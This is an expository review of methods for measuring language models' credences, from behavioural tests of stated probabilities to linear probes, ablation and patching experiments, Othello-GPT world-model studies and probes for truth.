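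A stated probability was a good measurement of $z$ in capable models. Smolin and Wilder compared predictions from the numerical report alone with predictions from all the other available responses, counting only the concordance above 0.5. For example, if the other responses gave a concordance of 0.90 and the report alone gave 0.87, the report would capture 0.37/0.40, or about 93%, of the predictive performance. The actual share was above 90% for the best models and considerably lower for weak ones.

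In these tests the assessor had already seen how the model responds to each type of question. Transfer tests remove that advantage. Smolin and Wilder gave the threshold questions, bets and error-cost questions a common link that depends on the stated threshold $t$:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(a = 1 \mid z) = \alpha + \beta\,\big[\operatorname{logit}(z) - \operatorname{logit}(t)\big]$$

They fitted this link on two of the three types and predicted the third, then did the same with subjects, and finally held out a type and a subject together. For the most capable models, concordance stayed close to 1 and $R^2$ was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Predictions were significantly less accurate for weaker models.

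### Could one number fit anything?

If the links could take any form, the digits of $z$ could list the responses, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Smolin and Wilder rule this out by requiring every link to rise with $z$ and by scoring predictions only on responses they held back. They also tried more flexible rising curves and a second hidden number, which might have captured something like caution. Neither noticeably improved the predictions for any combination of model and subject.

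A habit of choosing the first option can't explain the results either. In every decision, the first option is the one that makes sense if credence is high, but in the kidney-disease rating and range questions it is the lowest answer. Such a habit would therefore make the decisions imply a higher credence than the reports.

A more serious difficulty is that a simple risk calculator would pass the test. If a program computes a patient's risk from age and blood pressure, then compares it with whatever threshold the user sets, its decisions are perfectly predictable from one number. Wilder accepts on his blog that a system can be predictable without having beliefs. He adds that the prediction must work by treating the system as at least roughly rational, since any behaviour could be explained by strange enough beliefs and preferences. Interpretationists in philosophy hold that having beliefs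 consists in being predictable in this way. The test therefore supports attributing beliefs only in the thin sense used so far, and only for single decisions about yes-or-no facts.

A good score also doesn't show that $z$ exists inside the network before the model is asked the question. Every prompt included an instruction to reason before answering, so the model may have computed a new estimate each time.

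### When equivalent questions get different answers

Suppose a model's effective threshold is 20% when it is told to screen at 20%, but 30% when it is offered the equivalent bet. With the same steepness as before and a $z$ of 0.25, it screens 70% of the time and accepts the bet 32% of the time. Both responses become more likely as $z$ rises, and an assessor who has fitted a separate link to each question can predict both, even though they look incoherent together. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often had higher thresholds for bets. They don't call this irrational, since a cautious person might behave the same way. In their strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the thresholds were closest to the instructed ones and differed little between wordings.

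Separate links make the main test easier to pass, because they correct for any constant difference between wordings. The transfer tests use a common link, which can't correct for such differences, and this helps explain why weaker models lost more accuracy on them. Smolin and Wilder conclude that even weaker models can have degrees of belief, though perhaps not in the form of probabilities.

A model can also have a correct credence and apply it badly when making a decision. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated errors in the probability from errors in applying it, using artificial data for which they knew the correct probability. They calculated how much a model would lose by acting on its reported probability, and how much its actual choice added to or subtracted from that loss. When given the probability,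 GPT-5.5 reliably made the best choice with medium reasoning, but only 87% to 90% of the time without reasoning. Training a model on decisions alone improved its decisions without a corresponding improvement in its reported probabilities, so good decisions are weak evidence that a model's stated credence is accurate.

The gap can be larger in agents that act over many steps. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and still chose to move that way. Three examples don't show how common this is, but *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) also finds that stated belief and chosen action can disagree in games with hidden information. An assessor therefore can't assume that Smolin and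 Wilder's results extend to agents.

### Assertion without belief

People normally assert only what they believe, which is why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd even though both halves could be true. Philosophers call this Moore's paradox. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether a character called Robin makes sense when she says such sentences. The models mostly said she doesn't. When Robin was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, the models accepted the sentences more often, by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, so they were not just reacting to a familiar string of words.

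Zheng and colleagues then asked the models what Robin could say in various situations and, separately, what situation she could be in when she says something. The two sets of answers didn't match. If Robin's evidence shows that it is raining but she believes it isn't, the models had her say only that it isn't raining. But when given the paradoxical sentence, they judged that she might say it in that same situation. In their written reasoning, the models often recalled the paradox and applied a rule about it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers.

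The experiment weakens one argument for trusting a model's assertions, which is that a system that recognises the link between assertion and belief must also follow it in its own assertions. It doesn't show that the models assert things they don't believe, because it concerned Robin's beliefs. An assessor who wants to use a statement such as "I'm 80% sure" as a measurement should check it against the model's other responses.

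### Do stable credences need symbolic propositions?

Soru (2026), in *Semantic Bayesian World Models*, argues that a language model's credences attach to phrasings instead of propositions, because its knowledge consists of statistical associations between pieces of text. On this view, stable credences require a store of propositions, each with the same identity in every language and a probability that obeys the rules of logic. If every courier is a visitor, for example, the probability that someone is a courier can't exceed the probability that they are a visitor. According to Soru, a pure language model would refute the claim if its credences stayed coherent under paraphrase and translation and it combined them correctly across everything they imply.

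Smolin and Wilder's results count against the strongest version of this view, that credences belong only to phrasings, because a number inferred from bets also predicted decisions framed in terms of how bad each error would be. But their questions varied the decision much more than the description of the fact. Smolin and Wilder didn't translate the questions or ask about facts that imply one another, so they didn't meet Soru's conditions.

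Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested some of those conditions with 30 scenarios, each a set of forecasting questions. They looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose a model gives 60% to one of two outcomes and 50% to the other, and exactly one must occur. At those prices, bets that pay $1 if they win cost 60 cents and 50 cents, so buying both costs $1.10 and returns $1. The rules they checked included giving the same event the same probability under different descriptions, and never giving an event a higher probability than something it implies. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to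 one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

The failures across conversations fit Soru's diagnosis, and Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models lack a persistent common representation. But a Dutch book is a very strict test, since probabilities of 30% and 31% for the same event are enough to make one. Smolin and Wilder's method treats such a difference as noise. The models do better within a conversation, so they can evidently apply the rules without an external database. But they do so when they can read their earlier estimates in the text, which is a little like having a database.

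Soru also allows that the required structure might already exist inside a model's weights. This makes the claim much harder to refute, because even a perfectly coherent language model could then have symbolic propositions, and only examining the network's internals could show whether it does. An assessor can still test the behavioural part of the claim by adding translations and implied facts to the 16 questions and checking whether the same $z$ predicts those responses too.

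### Whose belief is it?

The results across conversations raise the question of what holds the belief. It could be the base model, meaning the weights alone, or an instance, meaning the weights together with the text of a particular conversation. Wilder also considers personas, the characters a model can adopt. If two personas give incompatible answers, the model might be a platform that simulates several believers, or a single believer whose own views underlie all the personas.

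Smolin and Wilder compared the base model with its instances by branching. They asked Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 to reason about a case, without asking for a number, and sampled five pieces of reasoning for each case. From each piece they sampled five answers to a question about the probability. With 30 cases per subject, this gave 750 answers for each model and subject.

In the experiment, the reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation between answers about the same case. It would have accounted for nearly all of the variation if the answers after one piece of reasoning all lay near 20% and those after another all lay near 40%, and for none of it if both sets were equally scattered around 30%. Two instances with the same weights and evidence can therefore end up with different credences because they reasoned differently.

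A further experiment collected all 16 responses after each of 20 pieces of reasoning per case. Responses that followed the same reasoning generally predicted one another better, sometimes much better, than responses that followed different reasoning. But responses that followed different reasoning usually still predicted one another better than chance, so instances of a model also have a good deal in common. The $z$ in the main experiment is closer to what instances have in common, because each of the 16 responses came from a separate prompt with separate reasoning.

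A model's beliefs don't necessarily become steadier as a conversation gets longer. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' beliefs stay consistent as the context grows. They found that model size alone didn't improve consistency, but further training on code and mathematics did.

The right unit depends on the purpose of the assessment. A hospital that wants to predict what its medical assistant will do should question the assistant with its usual instructions and the relevant conversation in place. A developer who wants to know what training put into the weights should combine responses from many separate runs. The same comparison would work for personas, which Smolin and Wilder didn't test. An assessor could infer $z$ from one persona's responses and use it to predict another's. If those predictions were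 as good as predictions within a single persona, the assessor would have little reason to credit the two personas with separate beliefs.

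## Reading states from activations and checking that the system uses them

A number inferred from bets and ratings can predict a model's decisions even if it exists only in the assessor's calculation. To find out whether the network computes anything like it, the assessor must examine its activations. A probe can show that the activations contain a state of the candidate world model, and altering them can show whether the network relies on that state.

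### Fitting a probe

Probing has four steps.

1. Run the network on many inputs and save the activation at a chosen layer each time.
2. Label each activation with the state, or the belief state, that the candidate world model assigns to the input.
3. Fit a simple function from activations to labels, using only some of the inputs.
4. Apply the function to the remaining inputs and measure its errors.

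Shai and colleagues use a linear function with an offset:

$$b \approx W a + c$$

Here $a$ is the activation, $b$ is the belief state, $W$ is a matrix with one row for each hidden state, and $c$ is a list of offsets. Linear regression finds the $W$ and $c$ that minimize the average squared error. If the labels are categories, such as "black disc" or "empty square", the probe computes $\text{softmax}(Wa)$ and picks the most probable category.

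Suppose the fitted row for state A, in the earlier example of the machine with hidden states A and B, has weights 0.1 and 0.1 and an offset of 0.2. If a "1" produces the activation (3, 2), the probe gives a credence in A of 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 = 0.7. The ideal observer's credence is 0.682, so the error is 0.018.

An activation can have thousands of numbers, so a regression probe can fit a small set of examples perfectly even if the labels are nonsense. Only its errors on inputs left out of the fit show how well it works. Researchers often report these errors as an $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the average, and negative for one that does worse.

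### What the controls expose

A probe can score well on new inputs for reasons that have little to do with what the network has learned. To check for this, each control repeats the procedure with one thing changed.

| Control | What the assessor changes | What a good score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | gives each kind of input an arbitrary label | the probe can memorise |
| Shuffled labels | swaps the true labels between inputs | the fit comes from the procedure, not the activations |
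| Untrained network | probes a copy with random weights | the information survives random mixing, so training wasn't needed |
| Raw input | fits the probe to the input itself | the network didn't have to compute the state |
| Simpler probe | limits the probe's size | the probe wasn't doing the work itself |

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the random-label control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an early language network, for parts of speech. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. They define *selectivity* as the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

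| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes have similar scores in the first column, but the second column shows that the large probe could have reached its score mostly by recognising words. The control can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise in the first.

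When selectivity is low, the assessor can't tell whether the probe relied on irrelevant features, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), so low selectivity doesn't prove that the network lacks the property. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the same probes read an untrained network, so that accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unnatural because it gives each word only one tag, whereas an English word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring the length of the shortest description of the labels given the activations, which penalises a probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule.

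A control works best when the assessor designs it to test for a particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which internal states go with success on a task. Success was more common at some positions in the text than at others, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which left each position's success rate unchanged. The real probes still ranked successes above failures more reliably than the control probes, by an average of 28 percentage points for one model and 26 for the other.

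### A fractal of belief states

Shai and colleagues chose a process, called Mess3, whose belief states form such an intricate pattern that a match is unlikely to be an accident. Mess3 has three hidden states and prints one of three symbols at each step. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studies the same process. In one version from that paper, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. It then prints the symbol that belongs to its new state (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.6, and each other symbol with probability 0.2. An ideal observer that starts with equal credences in the three states would update them as follows.

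| Symbols seen | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| A, A | 0.735 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| A, B | 0.316 | 0.513 | 0.171 |
| B, A | 0.513 | 0.316 | 0.171 |

A point in a triangle can represent three probabilities that add up to one, with each corner standing for certainty about one state. One symbol leads to three possible points, two symbols to nine and three symbols to 27. Updating on an A shrinks the whole triangle into a smaller region nearer the corner for state 1. The points for histories ending in A therefore form a shrunken, distorted copy of the whole pattern, as do the points for histories ending in B or C. Each copy contains three smaller copies, and so on without end, so the pattern is a fractal.

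The transformer received only strings of symbols. Shai and colleagues calculated the belief state for every input and fitted the regression to predict it from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream. The fractal appeared when they plotted the regression's outputs. It emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and plotted the other 80%. For the shuffled control, they kept all the points of the fractal but assigned them to the wrong inputs. The regression then mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle, which is the best guess when the activation carries no information about the label. So the method doesn't produce a fractal from just any set of activations.

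For Mess3, however, the belief state is easy to recover from the network's output. In the version above, the forecast for an A is 0.26 plus 0.22 times the credence in state 1, so anyone with the three forecasts can calculate the three credences. Any network that predicts this process well must have the belief state in its last layer in some form. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would not call such a world model emergent, though the linear arrangement still shows how the network stores the belief state.

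### Different futures behind the same forecast

A second process avoids this problem. It prints two random binary digits, then a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, and repeats. Suppose an observer knows where each group of three begins. After seeing the first digit, the observer's forecast for the second is 50% whether the first was 0 or 1. But if the second digit is 1, the third is certain to be 1 if the first was 0, and certain to be 0 if the first was 1. Storing only the current forecast is therefore again not enough to predict later digits.

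This process has 36 distinct belief states, and many of them give the same next-token forecast. Shai and colleagues could not recover the belief states from any single layer, including the final residual stream, but they could recover them from all the layers joined into one long vector. They then measured the distance between the network's representations of each pair of belief states. The distances between the true belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in these distances, while the distances between next-token forecasts accounted for 31%.

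The final layer only needs to encode the next forecast, so a network can drop distinctions there that it still carries in earlier layers. An assessor who probed only the final layer would have wrongly concluded that the network treats these histories alike. Joining the layers gives the regression more numbers to fit with, so it becomes more important to test it with shuffled labels and held-out inputs.

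A failed linear probe doesn't show that a network lacks the belief states either. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves this process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. They acknowledge that their processes are tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. The belief state for a board game or for ordinary language would have more numbers than the residual stream, so a network could store it only in compressed form. They also did not test whether their transformers use the belief states that the probe finds.

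### How attention builds a belief state

Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, each time starting from the result of the previous update. A layer of attention collects information from all earlier tokens at once, so it has no running belief to update. Simplex, the research organisation behind the fractal study and its sequel, describes this difference as a deep tension.

Piotrowski and colleagues worked out the closest that a single layer of attention can come. It can add up a separate correction for each earlier token, where a correction depends only on that token and how far back it is:

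$$r = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \big( \pi\, T^{|z_s}\, T^{\,d-s} - \pi \big)$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the belief before any symbols, $d$ is the current position and $z_s$ is the symbol at position $s$. $\pi\, T^{|z_s}$ is the belief after that symbol alone. Each further multiplication by $T$ carries this belief forward one step, so the symbol becomes weaker evidence about the current state. In the version of Mess3 above, each step multiplies a correction by 0.55.

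An A raises the credence in state 1 from 0.333 to 0.600, a correction of 0.267. After "A, A" the sum is 0.333 + 0.267 + 0.55 × 0.267 = 0.747, close to the exact 0.735. After a third A, the sum is 0.827, while Bayes' rule gives 0.788. The sum overshoots because it counts each A as if the others had not already made state 1 likely.

These approximate beliefs form a fractal that differs from the true one. Piotrowski and colleagues found it in the residual stream after attention and before the feed-forward network, which then transforms it into the true one. The theory also predicted that the attention weights would shrink by the same factor per step, and they did so almost regardless of which symbols the input contained. The predicted fractal fitted well when each state printed its own symbol with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and the fit gradually worsened outside that range.

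Another prediction is that transformers with a single attention head will do worse on machines that usually leave their current state. For these machines, an A one step ago is evidence against state 1, but an A two steps ago is evidence for it. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't represent this alternating influence. Transformers with one head did predict such processes worse, and a second head fixed the problem, with one head supplying the positive corrections and the other the negative ones. Such predictions are a harder test than a probe score because they concern how the network computes the belief as well as whether a probe can read it.

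### Beliefs about two interacting agents

Ordinary text often depends on several people or processes that influence one another. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, trained transformers on sequences from two simple agents, each of which receives the other's last output as its input. One agent has three hidden states. The other has two, and the observer must also track which of two actions that agent took last. A single belief state covering every combination needs 11 numbers. But Ehrlich and colleagues prove that if the beliefs about the two agents start out independent, they stay independent, so two separate belief states with five numbers in total are enough. In a larger system of five agents with three states and three actions each, separate belief states need 40 numbers instead of 59,048.

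Linear probes recovered the separate beliefs about the two agents from the final layer, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. Probes for shuffled beliefs scored about zero. The number of dimensions in which the activations varied also fit the smaller representation, which keeps the two beliefs separate.

In a version of the experiment with the agents' roles swapped, probes already reached an $R^2$ of at least 0.83 on the untrained control network. The sequences were only eight steps long, and the latest tokens largely determine the belief, so even a network with random weights can pass on much of the information a probe needs. Without this baseline, an assessor who found an $R^2$ of 0.83 in a trained network might have attributed it to training. Training still made a large difference, reducing the remaining error by a factor of 40 to 280.

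### Readable but unused

A probe that passes every control may still read information that the network doesn't use to produce its output. An assessor can test whether it does by changing the activation and seeing whether the output changes.

*Ablation* removes information by replacing an activation, or its component along the probe's direction, with zero, an average or a random value. If the network's predictions get worse, it needed some of the information that was removed. But features share directions in large networks, so the predictions may have got worse because the network lost a feature other than the one being probed.

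*Patching* replaces part of an activation with the same part from a run on another input, called the donor. The experiment that swapped "Texas" for "California" inside Claude 3.5 Haiku used patching. If the output changes to what the donor's state implies, the replaced part carried the state.

*Steering* adds a vector $v$ to the activation, multiplied by a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

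The test is most convincing if the assessor specifies in advance what the output should change to. Ehrlich and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate this exactly. They replaced the belief about one agent with the belief from an unrelated sequence, left the belief about the other agent alone, and calculated the forecast for the new combination. The edited network's forecasts moved about 98% of the way from the original forecast to this target. When they moved the belief only part of the way, the forecast also moved part of the way.

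This worked only after they stopped using the probe's directions for the edit. Suppose one number in an activation follows a belief faintly but exactly, and no later layer reads it. Another follows the belief strongly but also carries other information, and the later layers do read it. A regression may rely on the faint, clean copy, and changing that copy would have no effect. Ehrlich and colleagues therefore fitted a regression in the opposite direction, from beliefs to activations:

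$$h \approx c + \sum_f E_f\, b_f$$

Here $b_f$ is the belief about agent $f$, and $E_f$ describes how the activation changes with that belief. To change the belief from $b_f$ to $b_f'$, they added $E_f (b_f' - b_f)$ to the activation.

In two further pairs of agents, the edits moved the forecasts only 90%, 74%, 69% and −41% of the way to the target. The negative figure means that the forecast moved away from the target. When they removed the part of that edit that overlapped with the directions for the other agent's belief, −41% became 14%, so the edit had been damaging that belief as well. They don't know why these pairs behave differently from the rest.

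### Othello-GPT

The best-known case combines probes and interventions. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random but legal games of Othello. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The network received only lists of moves such as "C5", without the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93% before. To rule out memorised games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The error rate on the test games was still 0.02%.

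Li, Hopkins and colleagues then looked for the board in the activations. Linear probes for black, white and empty squares got at least 20% of squares wrong. Non-linear probes, which were small networks, got only 1.7% wrong. On an untrained network, both kinds of probe got 25% to 29% wrong, so the extra power of the non-linear probes wasn't enough to explain their success. The researchers concluded that the network represents the board in a non-linear way.

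Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had done poorly because they were trained to label discs by colour. The network predicts moves for both players under the same rules, so the next move depends on whether each disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Suppose the activation's value along one direction is positive for "mine" and negative for "yours". A positive value then means a black disc on Black's turns and a white disc on White's, so over a whole game the direction is almost useless to a linear probe for colour. A non-linear probe can work out the colour by combining this value with information about whose turn it is, but the probe is then doing part of the calculation itself.

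Linear probes correctly classified 99.6% of squares at the best layer with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with 75% with the colour labels. The candidate world model had the right board but labelled its squares in a way that didn't match the network's representation. A board has 64 squares, so even at 99.6% accuracy, nearly a quarter of all boards would have at least one misclassified square if the errors were independent.

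Both teams also edited the board state encoded in the activations. Changing one disc from white to black changes which moves are legal, so the assessor can list in advance the moves that the network should predict after the edit. Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the output of their non-linear probe matched the altered board. They then took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out.

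| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc, board reachable in play (Li, Hopkins and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc, board unreachable in play (Li, Hopkins and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The unreachable boards are the strongest evidence in the table. No legal game leads to them, so the network can't have learned the correct responses by memorising games. It must apply something like the rules of Othello to the board represented in its activations. Nanda and colleagues got equally good results by simply adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to each layer, which also confirms that the network uses these directions to represent those states.

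### Does the board explain every move?

If the network always computed the board before the moves, the board should be complete in an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this by finding the first layer at which the probe classified all 64 squares correctly and the first at which the predicted moves were all correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. Variants of the test that didn't require a perfect board showed the same trend.

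The network may also use simpler local rules. Late in the game most squares are full, and an empty square is increasingly likely to be a legal move. A rule such as "this square is empty and has the player's own discs around it" could then often give the right answer without the rest of the board. Yet edits to the board representation still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the representation still affected the output. The network can apparently reach the same prediction in more than one way.

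The architecture is another reason to expect shortcuts. A game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers, so it can't replay the game one move at a time. Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads collect only the current player's earlier moves and others only the opponent's. They also found a direction for discs that have just changed colour. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on an Othello network with a single layer. Much of the board must therefore be available after a very shallow calculation. This makes the probe's success less surprising, so most of the evidence has to come from the edits.

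Local rules would also help reconcile these results with those of Vafa and colleagues, whose fine-tuned networks often predicted a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the true one. A network can represent most of the board in its activations and still rely on cruder features when it learns a new task. An assessor who reports that a network "has a model of the board" should say in which positions the edits worked and whether the network represented the legal moves before it represented the board.

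### Simulators that work from pixels

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two learned simulators of Atari games, which let an agent practise without the real game. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND starts with noise and gradually turns it into the next frame. Zhang took the true positions and scores from the games' memory and fitted probes on 10,000 frames per game. The table gives the $R^2$ of linear probes for Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks.

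| Probe reads | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS, best layer | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, best layer | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are not evidence that the networks learned anything, because a linear probe does equally well on the pixels. The ball is more interesting because the pixel probe fails on it. But the probe's result of −1.31 is much worse than guessing the average position, which suggests that it overfitted. A 64-by-64 image has at least 4,096 numbers, and each probe had only about 8,000 frames to learn from. The position of a bright ball on an empty background is a linear function of the pixels, so a better-fitted probe might have recovered some of it. Comparing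 the networks with this baseline therefore probably overstates how much they had to compute.

Most of IRIS's information about the ball is present before its transformer runs. A probe on the component that compresses the frame predicts the ball's horizontal position with an $R^2$ of 0.83, and the transformer raises this by only 0.02. A single frame doesn't show which way the ball is travelling, and Zhang accepts that probes on single frames may miss what the transformer computes over time. A probe for the ball's velocity would better test whether the simulator tracks the state it needs for prediction.

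In DIAMOND, the result depends heavily on the probe. In one of the later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27, while a non-linear one scored 0.91. The linear score was highest in the middle of the network, where the image is most compressed. In Pong, which has no bricks, linear probes for the ball scored much higher in both simulators, at 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

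Zhang then tested whether IRIS uses what the probes found. He ablated each of the 16 tokens in turn by replacing it with zeros, an average or a random token. The tokens' order of importance was nearly the same for all three replacements, and the token covering the score and some of the bricks mattered most. The size of the effect correlated moderately with the ball's distance from the token in Breakout (about 0.56), but only weakly in Pong (0.13). Zhang also steered the model by shifting activations in the fifth layer along the probes' directions. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96, and he concludes that IRIS uses these representations.

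### When an intervention misleads

The steering result supports less than Zhang claims, because a push in any direction would probably change the predictions. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it. Suppose an activation is (3, 4, 0), with a length of 5, and an assessor adds 40 to the third number. The length becomes about 40, and rescaling it back to 5 shrinks the first two numbers to roughly an eighth of their size. The later layers lose most of the original information, whatever the third number stands for. Zhang doesn't report a comparison with random pushes of the same length. He also doesn't report whether the simulated ball moved to where the push should have put it, which would have been a much more specific test.

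Large pushes can also produce effects that never occur in normal use. A unit in a later layer might respond only to values above 10, while ordinary inputs produce values between −3 and 3. Steering with a strength of 20 would switch it on and change the output.

Patching is safer because the values come from real runs, but it can still activate a path that is normally dormant. For example, an activation might contain two numbers. The first is 1 in state A and −1 in state B, and no later layer reads it. The second is 0 on every ordinary input, but if it rose above 0.5, a later layer would make the network answer "A". The network normally gets its answer from somewhere else.

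Suppose the assessor's probe has settled on the diagonal direction (1, 1), which separates the two states. The assessor patches an input in state B, whose activation is (−1, 0), using a donor in state A, whose activation is (1, 0). Patching along the diagonal changes the sum of the input's two numbers to the donor's, 1, but leaves the difference between them at −1. The result is (0, 1). The second number is now above 0.5, so the network answers "A", as it would if it stored the state along the diagonal. But the patch has only moved information about the state from the first number, which the network doesn't use, to the second, which can change the answer but doesn't normally carry the state.

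Patching the two numbers separately would expose the mistake. Neither patch has any effect, because no later step uses the first number and the second is 0 in both runs. The assessor could also record the range of values along each direction on ordinary inputs, which would show that the second number is never 1. In a real network the separate parts are harder to identify, so the assessor may have to compare several ways of making the same edit, as Ehrlich and colleagues did.

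An unusual activation doesn't always give a misleading result. Othello-GPT predicted the right moves for boards that can't occur. Ehrlich and colleagues moved a belief halfway towards another, which generally created one that no real sequence produces. The forecasts were still 16 to 56 times closer to the correct halfway forecast than to the nearer of the two original forecasts. A malfunctioning network would be unlikely to give such specific answers.

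An edit that has no effect can also be misleading. When Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed how one layer of Othello-GPT represented a disc, the next layer sometimes changed it back, because attention brought in information about the old board from earlier moves. They had to repeat the edit in every layer from the fourth onwards. If they had edited only one layer, they might have concluded that the network doesn't use its representation of the board.

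## Probing for truth and judging what the probe finds

An Othello board has 64 squares, so an assessor can label every one of them for a probe. Nobody could write a comparable list for everything a language model might discuss. Some researchers therefore probe for truth, a property that statements on every subject either have or lack. Herrmann and Levinstein describe what these researchers hope to find as a tag. At some point in its calculation, the model marks a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, then uses that mark to work out its output. An assessor who could read the tag could find out what the model takes to be true about cities or chemistry without first writing a world model for each.

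### A probe trained on labelled statements

The direct method is to collect statements known to be true or false and train a probe to tell the true ones from the false ones. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, did this with OPT-6.7b, a language model from Meta. They used 6,084 statements on six topics, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). About half were true. The probe was a small neural network that turned an activation into a probability that the statement was true. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning facts about the test topic, and it was fairly accurate.

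Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated this experiment on a larger Meta model, LLaMA 30b, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, two years before they proposed standards for belief. They also got good results at first. At layer 56 of 60, their best probes correctly classified 88% of statements about cities, 82% of scientific facts and 73% of statements about animals.

Then they negated the scientific statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. They had trained one set of probes only on affirmative statements about other topics, and a second set on those plus the affirmative scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies.

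| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts, first probes | Negated facts, second probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 (last) | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

The first probes did worse than chance, but better than a probe that ignored "not" completely. Such a probe would give each negated statement the same value as the original and be right only about 18% of the time. The second probes had examples of negation and the correct labels for the original facts, but still did only slightly better than chance. Results for companies were similar, at 43% to 56% for the first probes and 57% to 63% for the second.

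Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences but not in others. They accept that training on more examples of negation would probably produce better probes, but they worry that those probes could fail in the same way on another kind of sentence, since no training set contains every kind. The test shows only that these probes failed to find a mark for truth in LLaMA, which may still have one.

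### Contrast-consistent search

A probe trained on labels also learns the labellers' mistakes, and there may be no labels for the questions on which people most want a model's opinion. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels by using contrast-consistent search, a method that relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

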